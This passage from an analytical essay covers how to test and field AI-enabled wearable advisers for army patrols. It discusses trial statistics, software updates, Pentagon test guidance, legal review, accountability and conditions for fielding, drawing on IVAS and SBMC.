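No official results from tests of SBMC are public. DOT&E promises in its latest entry on IVAS to cover SBMC in future annual reports. GAO says only that the new contractor will use IVAS 1.2 headsets for continuous assessments with brigades, to inform the first phase. The rest of the public record is the deliveries, trials and plans that suppliers have announced. According to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army’s SBMC Program*, a House subcommittee has proposed a GAO report on how the Army is buying SBMC because it wants the Army to avoid repeating the mistakes of IVAS.

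### What 300 clean trials prove

Imagine that testers run 300 independent trials in which the device could make a dangerous error, such as showing a fallen bridge as standing, and it makes none. That does not prove that it never will. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of a clean record would be:

0.99^300 = 0.049, or about 5 per cent

A rate above 1 per cent would make a clean record even less likely, so the true rate is probably below 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* after *n* clean trials, so it takes about 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

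To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials if they see no errors, 473 if they see one and 628 if they see two. They have to fix the number of trials in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the results look good will eventually pass a bad device.

Even 1 per cent may be too high. If an army's patrols make 1,000 such decisions a week with the device, about ten of them will be dangerous errors.

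Trials from the same march are also not fully independent. Ten decisions on one march share the same weather, drone and tired leader, so if the device gets one wrong, it is more likely to get the others wrong. If the 300 trials came from 30 marches with ten decisions each, and results from the same march had a correlation of 0.2, they would estimate the device's error rate about as precisely as 107 independent trials.

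Equivalent number of independent trials = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 107

The upper limit on the error rate then rises from 1 per cent to about 2.8 per cent.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 300 trials were run on rainy nights, the limit for those conditions is about 9.5 per cent. If none were run in snow, the test provides no direct evidence of how the device performs there.

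A trial counts toward an error rate only if that error was possible in the trial. If one march in ten includes a fallen bridge, 300 ordinary marches give the device 30 chances to miss one. Testers can create more chances by planting problems, but they still need plenty of uneventful marches to measure false alarms.

Testers can add trials at low cost by playing recorded sensor data from thousands of bridges through the software overnight and counting its mistakes. They still need live marches, because a recording can't show whether a leader would have noticed those mistakes.

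#### What a software update does to the evidence

All 300 trials tested one version of the software. An update that retrains the bridge classifier makes the bridge trials out of date, though the step-counting results may still hold. Rewording the message "Bridge down" to "Possible obstruction" leaves the classifier as accurate as before, but leaders may stop acting on the warning.

Replaying old recordings through the new version of the software is a good first check. If the old and new versions agree in 294 of 300 cases, people have to examine only the other six. Developers who can see the recordings will tend to tune the software to them, so testers should keep some secret. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, in which case testers have to run each recording several times.

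Repeating all the live trials takes a month at ten a day, so a supplier that updates its software every two weeks will always release a new version before the last one has been fully retested. The buyer could allow urgent security fixes after a replay, and hold back changes to the advice for one or two larger releases a year, each tested on new marches. The alternative is what happened with IVAS, where people transferred their hopes from each version to the next and nobody tested the new one properly.

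### Official guidance, and who answers for a mistake

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual, DoDM 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It directs testers to evaluate people and system together and to keep testing as the software changes. In February 2025 the Pentagon followed it with a guidebook for developmental testing, which comes before operational testing. As written, this guidance is close to what the patrol's device needs.

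DOT&E, the office that oversees such tests, has since shrunk. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its staff cut from 94 to about 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The Army still tests equipment through its own test command, and DOT&E still published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, under an acting director. But the public knows how IVAS performed in 2022 largely because DOT&E approved the test plan, watched the test and published the findings, and with half the staff it will presumably be able to do that for fewer programmes.

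The Pentagon is also trying to buy faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes two memos from November 2025, one to make buying more flexible and another to abolish the department's system for setting requirements. That system was slow, but someone still has to write down what a device is supposed to do before testers can check whether it does.

#### Legal review

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has not ratified it, but Pentagon policy requires a legal review of new weapons. A device that only advises on routes is probably not a weapon. That may change if the software starts to label people as hostile, or if the headset connects to a weapon's sight, as IVAS did. An update could add such a function to a device that soldiers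 already wear, so the legal approval should name the functions and the software version it covers.

#### Responsibility

Under US Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but stay responsible for what their units do. If the patrol crosses at the ford on bad advice, the leader is responsible for that choice and the commander for sending the patrol out with the device. The Army applies the same principle to software agents in its cyber force. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands that force, says in TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs* that it has not let agents "assume risk on their own behalf". China's official position is similar. According to War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, the number of articles in the Chinese military's newspaper that gave human commanders the final authority rose from 45 in 2018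 to 153 in 2025.

The rule stops people from blaming the software, but it can be hard on a patrol leader who had five minutes and no way to check. Investigators should judge the leader by what the screen showed at the time, so the device must log it. They should then look for whoever could have prevented the error, such as the officer who approved the device for wet nights without trials in the rain.

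US courts generally don't hold a military contractor liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The supplier therefore has a reason, as the buyer does, to want the claim in writing.

### Fielding early, or waiting for the evidence

The main argument for fielding early is that users discover things testers don't think of. Land Warrior became useful after soldiers removed parts of it. Mario Roberts, chief AI officer for Army Intelligence, argues in ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence's CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps* that the Army won't learn unless it moves quickly.

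A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division has spent about a year introducing AI into all its staff sections. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, concluded that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space and are therefore poor at developing courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). This is one officer's judgement of the models his brigade had, and newer ones may do better. But it came from daily work, and learning it this way did little harm because a staff can throw a bad plan away.

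A patrol can't do that as easily once it has passed the turn-off. Early users are also unlikely to see the rarest errors. If the device gives important advice once a night and makes a dangerous error once in 300 nights, a patrol has an even chance of going almost seven months without seeing one, and by then its members may have stopped checking the advice. Roberts himself says the Army recently deployed an AI model in a way it later found unsuitable.

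Early delivery may not save time. In War on the Rocks' *Speed to Fielding Is Not Speed to Combat Power*, a former Army air-defence soldier argues that if a unit can't yet use a system well, the delay has only moved from the supplier to the unit. The writer proposes a formal limit on how many days an operator needs to become proficient under realistic conditions. The writer now works for a defence contractor and acknowledges a commercial interest, but the measure would be easy to add to the patrol's test.

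GAO's position combines parts of both arguments. It found that leading companies show prototypes to users early, review the case for a product at least every six months, and wait until a basic version works before spending the most money. The Army collected soldiers' opinions of IVAS early, but it also built thousands of headsets before it had good evidence that they helped. GAO estimates the programme's cost at $1.8 billion. The Army could have let a few units use the headsets early and still waited to mass-produce them.

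It makes sense to field a wearable adviser's functions separately. Maps and repair procedures can go out early because soldiers can check them. The device can generate advice in the background, recording it without showing it to the leader, and analysts can then compare the record with what happened. This would produce hundreds of trials without endangering a patrol. It can't show how leaders would respond to the advice, so the marches with planted errors would still be necessary.

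### Conditions for fielding

An army could reasonably let patrols use the advice once it can confirm the following:

- Patrols did better with the device than with a map, a radio and their current equipment, on measures the buyer had chosen beforehand, at night and without a network.
- When the device was wrong or silent, soldiers noticed the problem about as often as they did without it.
- The number of clean trials is large enough for the error rate the commander will accept, and the handbook lists the conditions that nobody has tested.
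- Soldiers can see which software version they have and return to the previous one.
- The device logs what it shows, and a named officer has approved it for this kind of mission.
- Leaders can finish the mission with the device switched off.

The last condition takes the most work to maintain. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* lists navigation, observation and decision-making among the skills that fade when soldiers train for long periods with technology that does the work. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) proposes that commanders draw a "competence line" by deciding which tasks to give to machines, which to share with them and which soldiers must be able to do alone. Commanders would then train and assess soldiers accordingly.

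For the patrol, the device could take over counting steps and sorting out duplicate reports. The leader and the device could choose the route together. The leader would still have to find the patrol's position with a map and compass, work out an arrival time from distance and pace, and remember the commander's intent and the ban on entering the village. The leader should also know to ask anyone who reports on a bridge whether they saw it themselves.

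An examiner could use an ordinary exercise to check whether a patrol leader can keep track of the mission without the device. At 02:25, for example, the examiner switches the device off without warning and asks the leader where the patrol is, what the deadline is for choosing a route, and what the commander would want if both crossings were closed. A leader who can't answer needs more practice with the map before taking the device on a mission.
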